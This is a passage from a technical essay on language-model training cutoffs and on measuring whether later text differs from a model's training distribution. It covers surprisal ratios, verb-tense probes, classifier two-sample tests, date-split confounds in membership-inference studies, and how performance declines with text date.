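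The test text is a set of court annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. They narrate the years 1645 to 1911 one by one, so a reader can see how surprisal changes with the date of the events. Some years may be harder to describe predictably than others, so Liu divides the model's surprisal by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with no such cutoff:

$$r(S) = \frac{\text{bits per character of Lüshi-1840 on } S}{\text{bits per character of Qwen2.5-7B on } S}$$

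Here *S* is the set of passages about a given period. For events up to 1820, *r* was 0.958, so the small historical model predicted the text slightly better than the modern one did. For events after 1840, *r* was 1.326. The ratio of the second value to the first is 1.38, with a 95 percent interval of 1.33 to 1.44. Replacing Lüshi-1840 with each of four other modern models gave ratios between 0.99 and 1.01.

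The rise starts before 1840 and takes decades. The last column of the table gives the share of six-character sequences in the annals that also occur in the training text.

| Events of | Surprisal relative to Qwen2.5-7B | Sequences also in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1645–1820 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 1820s | 1.04 | 13% |
| 1830s | 1.10 | 10% |
| 1840s | 1.20 | 9% |
| 1850s | 1.31 | 2–4% |

This is because court officials compiled the chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 only in 1856, after the emperor's death, so a library that stopped in 1840 would have had little official history of its last twenty years. Coverage of the recent election is thin in the same way, but on a shorter timescale.

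Liu tested this explanation with two smaller models of 294 million parameters. One was trained on the 1840 corpus, and the other on the same corpus plus 2.7 percent more text from the later court records and 113 later books. Their surprisal differed by no more than 2 percent in every decade up to the 1810s. The 1840 model's surprisal was 7 percent higher in the 1820s, when the added records begin, and 10 to 20 percent higher from the 1840s on. The additions lowered the ratio of late to early events from 1.33 to 1.16.

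That removes about half of the excess, and Liu doesn't claim to explain the rest. Even the enlarged corpus covers the later period more thinly, and Qwen may be better at predicting text about that period. The measure also depends on how much the training text overlaps with the sources of the annals, so a different test text could put the edge elsewhere. Models of old Chinese without an 1840 cutoff also show a rise, including one whose training collection contained the annals (1.09). Only one work in the test spans the cutoff. Several historians drafted it, but a comparison limited to one compiler's chapters still gave 1.40. The exact figures are therefore specific to this pairing of corpus and annals, but the comparison between the two smaller models is good evidence that coverage causes at least part of the ramp.

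### Verb tense and the current year

The probe in van Adrichem and colleagues' study asks the model for no facts at all. They give it the words "In 1960 there" and compare the probabilities of the next word. After a past year, English continues with "was" or "were"; after a present or future one, with "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms is the model's implied current year:

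$$\hat{y} = \min \{\, y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will}) \,\}$$

They ran the probe on 13 base models, which have been through pre-training only, and compared the results with the known end of the data. They did the same for the Wikipedia method from *Dated Data*, partly with their own measurements. Some of the results are:

| Model | Data cutoff | Best-fitting Wikipedia month | Year implied by verb tense |
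|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across all 13 models, the year estimated from verb tense was off by 0.85 years on average, and the month estimated from Wikipedia was off by 2.71 years. A version of the prompt that also names a month had an average error of 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo 2 7B, whose estimated cutoff was January 2029. Of the 13 yearly estimates, eight were too early, four were right and one was too late.

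The comparison is a little unfair to the Wikipedia method, which estimates the version of Wikipedia a model fits best. Van Adrichem and colleagues count the distance between that estimate and the data cutoff as error. But OLMo 2 1B may best fit the Wikipedia of 2018 and the grammar of 2023, in which case both estimates are right.

In a related test, the researchers scored whole sentences such as "The party was fun in 2019", changing the year each time. For all six models in this test, the probability rose towards the data cutoff and fell steeply there. Writers mention the current year constantly and next year far less often, so this pattern has a real boundary in the data. Facts do not follow this pattern. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 for the most recent case of 18 recurring events, such as the last city to host the Winter Olympics, the base models gave the answer that was current at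 the cutoff for only 4 percent of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81 percent.

The verb-tense year also changed during training. In OLMo 2 1B, it rose from 2021 after the first stage of pre-training to 2023 after the second, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In the 7B version, it rose from 2022 to 2024. The year indicated by counts of the same phrase in the training data rose too, from 2020 to 2024. A later stage with a small share of the tokens can therefore move a model's apparent cutoff by two years.

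Asking a model directly for the current year measures something different. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 1B's answers varied widely from prompt to prompt. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it consistently answered 2023. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 200 added to every number from 1000 to 9999, the model gave the year as 2223, while its verb tense still implied 2022. If fine-tuning shapes answers about the cutoff in a similar way, that could help explain why Grok-4 gave a cutoff so far from the one the evidence suggests.

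### Before and after by degrees

The mixture formula from the previous section gave each period a share of the training distribution. A more realistic version gives a separate share to each source *s* in each period *t*:

$$P^{tr} = \sum_{s} \sum_{t} \lambda_{s,t}\, P_{s,t}$$

The date rule depends only on whether the shares $\lambda_{s,t}$ are zero after the cutoff. But they can become very small well before that date, and the timing differs among news, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Suppose Eastmere elected a new mayor two months before the stated cutoff, and the training data contain 300 pages with the old name and six with the new one. If someone asks who the mayor is, the model will probably give the old name, whether the question comes the day before the cutoff or the day after.

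Leaving a gap of a few months around the cutoff, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, should keep most later text out of a forecasting test. It does much less about stale knowledge, because RedPajama's best-fitting version of Wikipedia was almost four years older than its newest copy. A model's release date is a firmer limit, since nobody can have trained the model on text from after that date, although the developer may still update the system prompt. For gpt-oss-120b, scores on dated events fell at September 2023, and OpenAI released the model in August 2025. Whether text from the almost two years in between comes "before" or "after" the training data depends on the source and is a matter of degree.

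## Testing whether later text differs from earlier text

A document's date is a poor guide to what a model has trained on, so it makes sense to compare the texts themselves. This is fairly easy for large collections but much harder for a single text, because two distributions can differ even when most texts from one resemble texts from the other.

### Two distances and an example

Suppose that up to the cutoff a newspaper covered three topics, and that afterwards a fourth took some space from the first.

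| Share of articles | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, *P* | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After the cutoff, *Q* | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

For the newspaper this is half of 0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0.05, or 0.05. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It equals one minus the probability that the two distributions share, so it was 0.1 in the earlier example with two texts, where the distributions shared 0.9.

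Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is closer to a language model's loss. It is the average number of extra bits of surprisal for someone who predicts texts from *Q* with the probabilities in *P*:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The divergence depends on the direction in which it is calculated. From old to new, the only nonzero term is 0.5 × log₂(0.50/0.45), so the divergence is small, at 0.076 bits. From new to old, the divergence is infinite because the new topic contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0).

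The KL divergence is infinite only because the table gives the new topic a share of zero in the old articles. If one old article in 10,000 had been about that topic, the divergence from new to old would be 0.38 bits, and for one in a million it would be 0.71 bits. The total variation distance would stay at about 0.05 either way. Nobody can tell a share of zero from a share of one in a million by reading a few thousand articles, so an infinite KL divergence is weak grounds for calling new text out-of-distribution. A language model also gives every possible token some probability, which keeps its loss finite.

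Now mix equal numbers of old and new articles and ask someone to guess which are which. An optimal rule is to answer "new" for the new topic and "old" for everything else. It gets every old article right and 5 percent of the new ones, so it is right 52.5 percent of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,TV(P, Q).$$

The evidence from a single article depends on its topic. *P* and *Q* give the likelihood ratio, and *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that this ratio equals, up to a known constant factor, the odds that a text comes from one sample rather than the other. With equal numbers of old and new articles, the constant is 1. An article on topic 1 then has odds of 0.45:0.50 of being new, which is a probability of 0.47. The probability is 0.5 for topics 2 and 3, and 1 for the new topic.

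The later collection as a whole is out-of-distribution because *Q* differs from *P*. But only one in twenty of its articles is atypical of the earlier ones, and the rest contain almost no sign of when they were written.

### The classifier two-sample test

With real text, nobody knows *P* and *Q*. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the guessing game into a statistical test that needs only a sample from each:

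1. Label every text in one sample 0 and every text in the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the *n* texts set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If both samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4*n*).

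With 1,000 test texts and the usual 5 percent significance level, the classifier has to get about 52.6 percent right. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. For a classifier with an expected accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ and a significance level α, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

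where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best classifier for the newspaper has ε = 0.025. It would detect the new topic with a probability of 0.47 from 1,000 test articles, and of more than 0.999 from 10,000.

This makes statistical significance useless as a definition of out-of-distribution. The newspaper's later articles would probably pass as in-distribution with 1,000 test articles and almost certainly fail with 10,000, even though the articles are no different. With enough texts, much smaller differences also become significant. By the same formula, 2.7 million test texts give the test 95 percent power to detect a classifier that is right 50.1 percent of the time, and web collections are far larger.

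The test would also detect a difference between two years from before the cutoff. Some names became more common between 2015 and 2016 and others less, so a large enough sample would distinguish the two years even if a model had trained on both. Differences within a single period can be just as clear. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried their test on papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Using about 200 test papers, a small neural network detected a difference between papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning in every trial. When both samples were Bayesian papers, it detected a difference in only 0.2 percent of trials. A model trained on all of the conference's papers would have both subjects in its training distribution.

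The size of the difference is more informative than its statistical significance. Because the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + *TV*/2, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60 percent implies a total variation distance of at least 0.2, and a better classifier might reveal a larger one. Checking which words the classifier relies on often shows that the difference has little to do with what a model needs to know. The test assumes that the texts are independent draws, so 300 reports of the same match would make a difference look better established than it is.

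### Guessing the date without the model

Much of the evidence about date splits comes from a flaw in research on membership inference. To test a membership inference method, researchers need texts that were in a model's training data and texts that were not, but these are difficult to identify when developers keep their data secret. Many researchers instead treated texts from well before the cutoff as members of the training data and texts from after it as non-members. A method could then score well by detecting that the later texts were different, even if it could not tell whether the model had been trained on a text.

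Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The best classifier for the newspaper would have an AUC of 0.54.)

The first test used Wikipedia articles from the Pile's training set as members and articles from its held-out test set as non-members. Five methods applied to the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58. The second test still used members from before March 2020 but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUCs rose to between 0.61 and 0.80.

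They explain the rise by overlap in wording. About a third or more of all seven-word sequences in the held-out articles also occurred in the training data (the paper gives both 32.5 and 39.3 percent). For the articles written three years later, the figure was 13.9 percent. They got nearly the same rise with held-out articles from the members' own period by keeping only those with an overlap of at most 20 percent. The AUC of the simplest method, which uses the model's loss, then rose from 0.52 to 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the date split.

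All of these scores use the model, but the "blind" methods that Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* do not. One uses the latest year a text mentions, another trains a classifier on word counts, and a third picks out individual words and short phrases that are much more common in one of the two sets of text. On eight published datasets, these methods did better than the best reported method that used a model.

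WikiMIA, one of those datasets, contains Wikipedia pages about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from after 2023. A classifier using only word counts identified 94.7 percent of members while misclassifying 5 percent of non-members. The best method with access to a model had identified 43.2 percent. Checking only whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52.3 percent.

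Text is easy to date when the periods compared are far apart, but Das and colleagues also found differences between papers from neighbouring months. They compared research papers from February 2023, the last full month in one model's training data, with papers from March. The terms "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" were about 25 times as common in March, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14 and submissions to the ICCV conference were due on March 8. However, few papers contained such terms. A rule based on words more typical of February identified 2.7 percent of the February papers while misclassifying 1 percent of the March papers. Random guessing with the same error rate would have identified 1 percent of the February papers.

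Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) published a similar study, *SoK*, in the same week. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of each dataset, using the counts of words that appear in at least 5 percent of documents, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. Their results cover a range of gaps and sources.

| Texts compared by word counts | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random training and test splits of seven sources in the Pile | 0.48–0.55 |
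| Research papers from February and March 2023 | 0.53 |
| Abstracts of research papers from before and after early 2024 | 0.60 |
| Full research papers from before and after a model's release | 0.69 |
| Old books posted online before and after a model's release, without their first and last tenths | 0.89 |
| Excerpts from books from before and after early 2023 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 and after 2023 | 0.99 |

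The score of 0.53 for neighbouring months has a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs, so it may not differ from chance. This classifier is also fairly crude, and a better one might detect more differences. Still, an abrupt change in the language of research papers at the cutoff should have been visible in this comparison. The abstracts show a modest difference, and the words that help distinguish earlier from later ones include "training" and "github", which fits a change in what researchers write about. In the full papers, the years in citations are the most useful feature for telling earlier papers from later ones.

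The test on old books shows how much a high score can depend on how a collection was assembled. Both groups come from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of public-domain books. The researchers matched the books' original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910, so that only the posting dates differ. The classifier separated the full books almost perfectly, mainly by using the standard text that the library adds at the start and end. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the score was still 0.89. The books posted later had less old formatting and fewer racist words, and one clue in the newer excerpts was "did not" instead of "didn't".

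Filtering the data can also introduce differences, even without a date split. Researchers removed every unseen text that shared more than 20 percent of its seven-word sequences with the training data. Word counts then separated the remaining medical papers from training texts with an AUC of 0.78, and the remaining code with an AUC of 0.86, because the filter had left unusual examples among the unseen texts.

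Later studies found the same problem. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, tested a simple classifier that did not use the model. It reached an AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, a newer dataset whose later Wikipedia pages date from after 2024, but only 0.58 on WikiMIA-hard. *Leak It* (2026) repeated the test on the original WikiMIA and got an AUC of 0.97 from word counts. On a random split of the Pile, its date detector scored 0.56, close to chance, although word counts still reached 0.65. Removing near-copies may explain why word counts did better than chance, given what Meeus and colleagues found.

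The problem also occurs in tests of whole collections. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) examines a method that compares a model's scores on a set of documents with its scores on held-out documents to decide whether the model trained on the set. With blog posts, differences in topic alone made the method wrongly report that unseen posts had been in the training data.

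Researchers have since found ways to avoid date splits. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses the order in which a model went through its shuffled training data. At any point in training, the text the model has not yet reached is new to it but has the same distribution as the text already used. *OLMo-Detect* chooses members (text in the training data) and non-members with similar dates, quality and vocabulary. Its two groups of academic papers have average dates one day apart in December 2022. A word-count classifier trying to tell members from non-members scores between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source.

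These studies show that texts on either side of a date split differ in at least two ways, in the model's exposure to them and in the text itself, and sometimes also in how researchers collected them. The studies don't show that the text changes at the cutoff. A blind classifier has no information about any model, so it would separate the Wikipedia pages equally well whether a model's training ended in 2015 or in 2025.

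### Scores for a single text

A user with one document can't train a classifier on its distribution. Methods for single texts instead score the text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. For surprisal, one can set the threshold using held-out old texts. If 95 percent of them average less than 1.1 bits per byte, a threshold of 1.1 flags 5 percent of ordinary old texts by mistake.

Flagging texts to which a model assigns low likelihood gives false alarms for texts that are hard to predict at any date, such as poems. It also misses texts that come from outside the training distribution but are easy to predict. This failure is best known from image models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that likelihoods alone could not identify a model's training set or inputs like it. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the standard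 example, in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The usual explanation is that the pictures of house numbers are simpler.

A sequence can be more probable than any other and still be atypical. Suppose you toss a coin 100 times, and it lands heads 90 percent of the time on average. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a surprisal of about 15 bits, while a particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a surprisal of about 47 bits. But there are so many sequences of the second kind that nearly every real run looks roughly like them. A run of 100 heads happens only about once in 38,000 runs, so seeing one is good evidence of a different coin.

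Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use this idea to test whether the likelihood of new inputs is close to what is usual for the model. An input can therefore fail by being either too probable or too improbable. They report that the test caught several of the difficult image cases. For text, it would catch a page that repeats one sentence 500 times, because surprisal falls to almost zero once the model has picked up the pattern. It would still pass a text that mixes very surprising and very predictable passages if the average surprisal was normal.

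Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with no errors would not solve the problem. Their argument concerns continuous data, where density depends on how the input is represented. If a number *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout that range. If someone records $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, so the input *x* = 0.1 now has nine times the density of *x* = 0.9. A density threshold could now separate these two inputs, although only their representation has changed.

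The argument does not carry over directly to language models, because they assign probabilities to discrete strings of tokens, and relabeling the strings doesn't change those probabilities. But the choice of measure still matters, since total surprisal, surprisal per token and surprisal per byte can rank the same texts differently. For example, a long, ordinary document can have a higher total surprisal than a short, bizarre one.

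Nor does high probability prove exposure, since a new football report can have low surprisal just by resembling thousands of old ones.

#### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio corrects for how hard a text is to predict in general. It compares the model's surprisal with that of a second, reference model, as in Zhang and colleagues' score for texts foreign to a task and Liu's study of Lüshi-1840. If a poem is hard for both models to predict, that difficulty cancels out. In Duan and colleagues' date split, a score based on such a ratio raised the AUC for the largest model from 0.68 to 0.80.

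The result then depends on the reference model. Ideally it would have trained on separate data from the same distribution, but developers tend to collect the same public web pages, and Duan and colleagues describe choosing a reference as difficult and largely a matter of trial and error. To date a text, one would want a reference trained on newer text as well, which may not exist yet. Even perfect models of the old and new distributions would give only the likelihood ratio from the newspaper example. For an article on topic 1, that ratio is 0.9, which still leaves a 47 percent chance that the article is new.

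#### Measuring distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar content usually get similar lists. One can measure how far a new text's embedding is from its nearest neighbour among the old texts:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert e(x) - e(x_i) \rVert$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of the new text and $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of an old text. A large distance between them suggests unfamiliar content. Embedding distance avoids some of the weaknesses of surprisal, since a paraphrase of an old report should stay close to the original even if its wording is odd. But an embedding condenses an entire text, so it can lose small details such as a changed name or number. Like any test of the text alone, it also can't detect that the answer to the mayor question has changed.

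#### Shifts that matter to the task and shifts that don't

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) helps explain why no single score works in every case. It divides a text's features into semantic features, which help determine the right answer to a task, and background features, which do not. In judging whether a review is positive, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic, while "movie" and "book" are background. Replacing film reviews with book reviews is therefore mainly a background shift, while introducing a class of answer that was absent from training is a semantic shift.

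The study compared two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. One used the perplexity of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the familiar texts. The other used the confidence of a classifier trained on the same texts, assuming this would be lower on foreign ones. Both models were small, with a little over 100 million parameters each. The table shows how well each detector separated familiar from foreign texts, and how much the classifier's accuracy on its task changed.

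| Familiar texts | Foreign texts | AUC of perplexity | AUC of confidence | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.99 | 0.58 | +0.6 |
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | 0.98 | 0.66 | −1.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from other genres (MNLI) | 0.97 | 0.76 | −12.2 |
| News in 5 categories | News in 36 other categories | 0.60 | 0.79 | Not applicable |

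Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift, and confidence did better in both pairs with a semantic shift. In the top row, which matters most for the date rule, perplexity separated film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier was slightly *more* accurate on the business reviews. In the third row, the detection score was nearly the same, but accuracy fell by 12 points. A detector can therefore correctly identify text as coming from a different source without helping to predict whether the model will make mistakes on it.

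Repetition caused errors here too, because the language model assigned higher probability to text with repeated words. Separating background features from semantic ones also requires a defined task. With a general-purpose model, the same new word can be a background feature in one request and a semantic feature in the next.

#### How well such scores work on recent models

*OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) is a large test of these scores, although it uses them to detect exposure, not to decide whether a text is out-of-distribution. It applied 15 methods that need no labelled examples to four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With dates, quality and vocabulary matched as far as the data allowed, the methods had an average AUC of 0.58. Plain perplexity reached 0.65, and the best method, which divides surprisal by the text's compressed file size, reached 0.68. Training a detector on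 labelled examples did no better.

Results varied widely by source. The better methods identified school arithmetic problems easily, with AUCs around 0.9, but averaged 0.50 on academic papers, which is chance. The average AUC over all 15 methods rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

The benchmark also has a version with members drawn at random, without the matching, so dates, quality and vocabulary could all differ between the groups. On mathematical web pages, removing the matching raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 but lowered that of the compression method by 0.31. On academic papers, one method gained 0.28 and another lost 0.17. The scores respond to differences between distributions, but not in a consistent direction. Two users who relied on different scores to recognize later text could therefore get opposite results.

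### The tests applied to the method paper

The method paper is hard to detect with these scores because it has only a few unfamiliar terms among a lot of ordinary prose. Suppose it has 8,000 tokens and would average 2 bits per token if nothing in it were new. The new name adds 30 bits where it first appears, but only 1 bit at each of 100 later mentions, because by then the model can copy it from earlier in the paper. The definition adds 2 bits to each of its 300 tokens. Together, these add 730 bits, which raises the average to about 2.09 bits per token. If older papers average anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4 bits, neither a surprisal threshold nor a typicality test would flag this one.

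Scoring each passage separately works better, since the definition averages about 4 bits per token. Another option is Min-K% Prob, one of the five methods that Duan and colleagues tested, which averages only over the least probable tokens in a text. But older papers also contain surprising tokens, including authors' names, numerical results and new methods. A held-out paper from 2019 that introduced a method could have the same pattern. The score would detect that the paper proposes something unusual, as a test for atypical text should, but it would not show that the paper came after the cutoff.

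A newer model trained on later papers about the method would assign a higher probability to the name and the definition. If that saved 500 of the 730 bits, a likelihood ratio for the whole paper could still fail to show it, because two models can easily differ by 0.1 bits per token for unrelated reasons, or 800 bits over 8,000 tokens. A ratio for each passage would be more likely to show the saving. If the paper came out yesterday, however, no model has trained on later work about it. An embedding of the whole paper would probably be close to those of other machine-learning papers, because they share most of its subject and vocabulary.

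How much the unfamiliar part matters depends on the request. If a librarian asks a model to sort the paper by field, the new name is a background feature, and the ordinary prose around it is enough to identify the field. If a student asks how the method works, the definition is a semantic feature, and the answer depends on a passage that makes up less than 4 percent of the tokens in any average over the whole paper.

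## How model performance changes with the date of the text

A word-count classifier can separate later papers from earlier ones by the years in their citations, but this does not show whether a language model will do worse on the later ones. To find out, researchers score the model on texts or questions from many dates and plot the scores by date. A lower score on later items has at least two possible causes, which would produce curves of different shapes.

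If a model does well on old items because they were in its training data, its score should drop at the cutoff, where that exposure ends, and then level off. If the score falls because text drifts over time, it should fall gradually, since text from the month after the cutoff hardly differs from text from the month before, while text from five years later differs much more.

### Separating a step from a slope

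A segmented regression estimates both effects at once. It fits one straight line to the scores before the cutoff and another to the scores after it:

$$y(t) = a + b(t-T) + c\,[t \ge T] + d(t-T)\,[t \ge T]$$

Here $y(t)$ is the score on items from month *t*, *T* is the cutoff, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The score just before the cutoff is *a*, the monthly trend up to that point is *b*, the jump at the cutoff is *c*, and the change in the monthly trend afterwards is *d*.

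Suppose a model takes a new exam every month, with *a* = 70 percent, *b* = −0.1, *c* = −4 and *d* = −0.3.

| Months from the cutoff | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 70 + 1.2 | 71.2 |
| Just before 0 | 70 | 70.0 |
| 0 | 70 − 4 | 66.0 |
| +12 | 70 − 1.2 − 4 − 3.6 | 61.2 |

The model averages 70.6 percent over the year before the cutoff and 63.6 percent over the year after it. Of the 7-point gap, the step at the cutoff accounts for 4 points, the existing downward trend for 1.2, and the steeper decline after the cutoff for 1.8. Comparing only the two averages wouldn't reveal this breakdown, because the gap would be the same if scores had just dropped 7 points at the cutoff, or if the exams had been getting steadily harder for years, lowering scores by 0.58 points a month with no change at the cutoff.

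The coefficient *c* measures everything that changes abruptly at the cutoff. Exposure is the most likely cause, but *c* would also include the effect of a switch to a different source of exam questions in the same month. Any drop in performance from drift should appear mainly in *d*, because the model trained on text from the earlier months and the distance from its newest training text starts to grow only after the cutoff. Trends unrelated to the cutoff, such as questions getting harder, appear in *b*. These effects are not fully separated when the cutoff is gradual. If coverage declines over the last year of the training data, some of the effect of exposure moves from *c* into *b*, and the step looks smaller than it is.

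### Predicting later news and abstracts

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first large measurements of this kind. The researchers trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. The stale model's text ended in September 2017, while the up-to-date model's also included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 held-out documents from those two years, 1,000 from each month. The researchers did this for two news collections and for abstracts of research papers on arXiv.

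| Test documents | Perplexity of up-to-date model | Perplexity of stale model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The largest of these increases is fairly modest when measured in bits, from 4.20 to 4.41 per word. The gap between the two models widened over the two test years in all three collections, as expected from drift.

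Neither model had trained on the test documents, so exposure to them can't explain the gap between the models. Months with unusually difficult documents can't explain it either, because they were difficult for both models. However, the up-to-date model may have trained on other newspapers' reports of the same events, which is similar to training on the test documents. The comparison also starts after the cutoff, so it can't show whether the stale model's performance also changed abruptly at that point.

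The stale model got worse fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were frequent in the smaller news test set but absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there, such as "Novichok", the name of a nerve agent. The stale model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 (9.4 bits) at a word's first mention in a document. At the second mention, it was 76 (6.2 bits) if the first was still within the text the model could use, and 2,719 if it wasn't. The new name in the method paper would become easier to predict in the same way.

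A larger model with 448 million parameters predicted the text better overall but went out of date just as quickly. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about today's models. The effect of the training cutoff depended heavily on the task. On 438 questions about who held a government office in 2019, models whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate. But on 2009 questions that each came with a news article, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

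Performance can also vary with the distance in time between the text and the training data when the text predates the cutoff. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained three small models on web crawls from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on sentences from 2011 news. Models trained on later crawls predicted the sentences less well. The sentences were older than all three crawls, so the date rule would count them as in-distribution for every model. Three models are not many, and the 2013 crawl may have contained more copies of the 2011 articles. Still, the result is consistent with performance falling as text gets further in time from the training data, whether the text is older or newer.

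### Compression of news, encyclopedia articles and papers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how well models released by other developers compressed text from 83 months, January 2017 to November 2023. Compression is another way to measure surprisal, because arithmetic coding can turn a text with a total surprisal of *S* bits into a file of about *S* bits. The compression rate is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so a lower rate is better. Since a byte has 8 bits, a rate of 8 percent means 0.64 bits per byte.

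One study tested 14 models on monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles, articles from the BBC's front page, program code, and the main text of arXiv papers. The models included Meta's LLaMA, whose training data came mostly from 2017 to 2020, and its successor Llama-2, which has a stated cutoff of September 2022. The two families performed about equally well on text from before 2020. On later text, LLaMA got worse quickly on both Wikipedia and the news. Llama-2 declined only gradually on Wikipedia, even after its cutoff, but its performance on BBC news held steady up to September 2022 and then fell sharply.

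The table shows the difference in compression rate, in percentage points, between text from 2023 and text from 2017 to 2022. A positive number means the 2023 text compressed less well.

| | Wikipedia | BBC news | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +0.33 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| LLaMA-65B | +1.10 | +0.75 | −0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | +0.62 | +0.71 | −0.06 |
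| Mistral-7B | +0.12 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| gzip | −0.12 | +0.80 | −0.07 |

Gzip, in the last row, is an ordinary compression program that looks for repetition within a file. It has no training data, so it can't go out of date. It did worse on the BBC articles from 2023, which suggests that they were somewhat harder to compress in general. But its compressed files grew by only about 2 percent, while LLaMA-65B's grew by about 10 percent, so harder text probably explains only part of the fall in performance on news.

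All 14 models did slightly better on arXiv papers from 2023 than on earlier ones. Li and colleagues suggest that academic writing has a consistent style. Gzip also compressed the 2023 papers slightly better, so they may have been a little easier, which could hide a small decline caused by drift. At each of three sizes, the LLaMA model improved less than the Llama-2 model, which has a later cutoff, and this hints at such a decline. However, the difference is only 0.002 to 0.003 bits per byte, and the two families differ in more than their cutoffs.

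This seems to conflict with the result of Lazaridou and colleagues, whose stale model did 7.9 percent worse on arXiv abstracts. But their models were small and trained only on abstracts, while Li and colleagues tested much larger general-purpose models on whole papers. The comparisons also differ, because a model can predict papers from 2023 as well as those from 2019 and still do worse on the 2023 papers than a model trained on papers from that year.

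The gradual decline on Wikipedia is hard to interpret because LLaMA-65B had probably memorized much of the site. It compressed the articles to about half the size that LLaMA-7B did, but compressed news and papers to a size only about a tenth smaller. Editors change an article a little at a time, so a memorized version matches the current one less and less. Not having seen the newer text in training would then cause a gradual decline instead of the sudden drop one would normally expect.

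Li and colleagues also had to guess most of the models' training cutoffs. Many developers had not published them, so the researchers relied on release dates and treated 2023 as the test period for every model. Some models may have trained on text from early 2023, which would make the measured decline too small.

### Models trained on one year at a time

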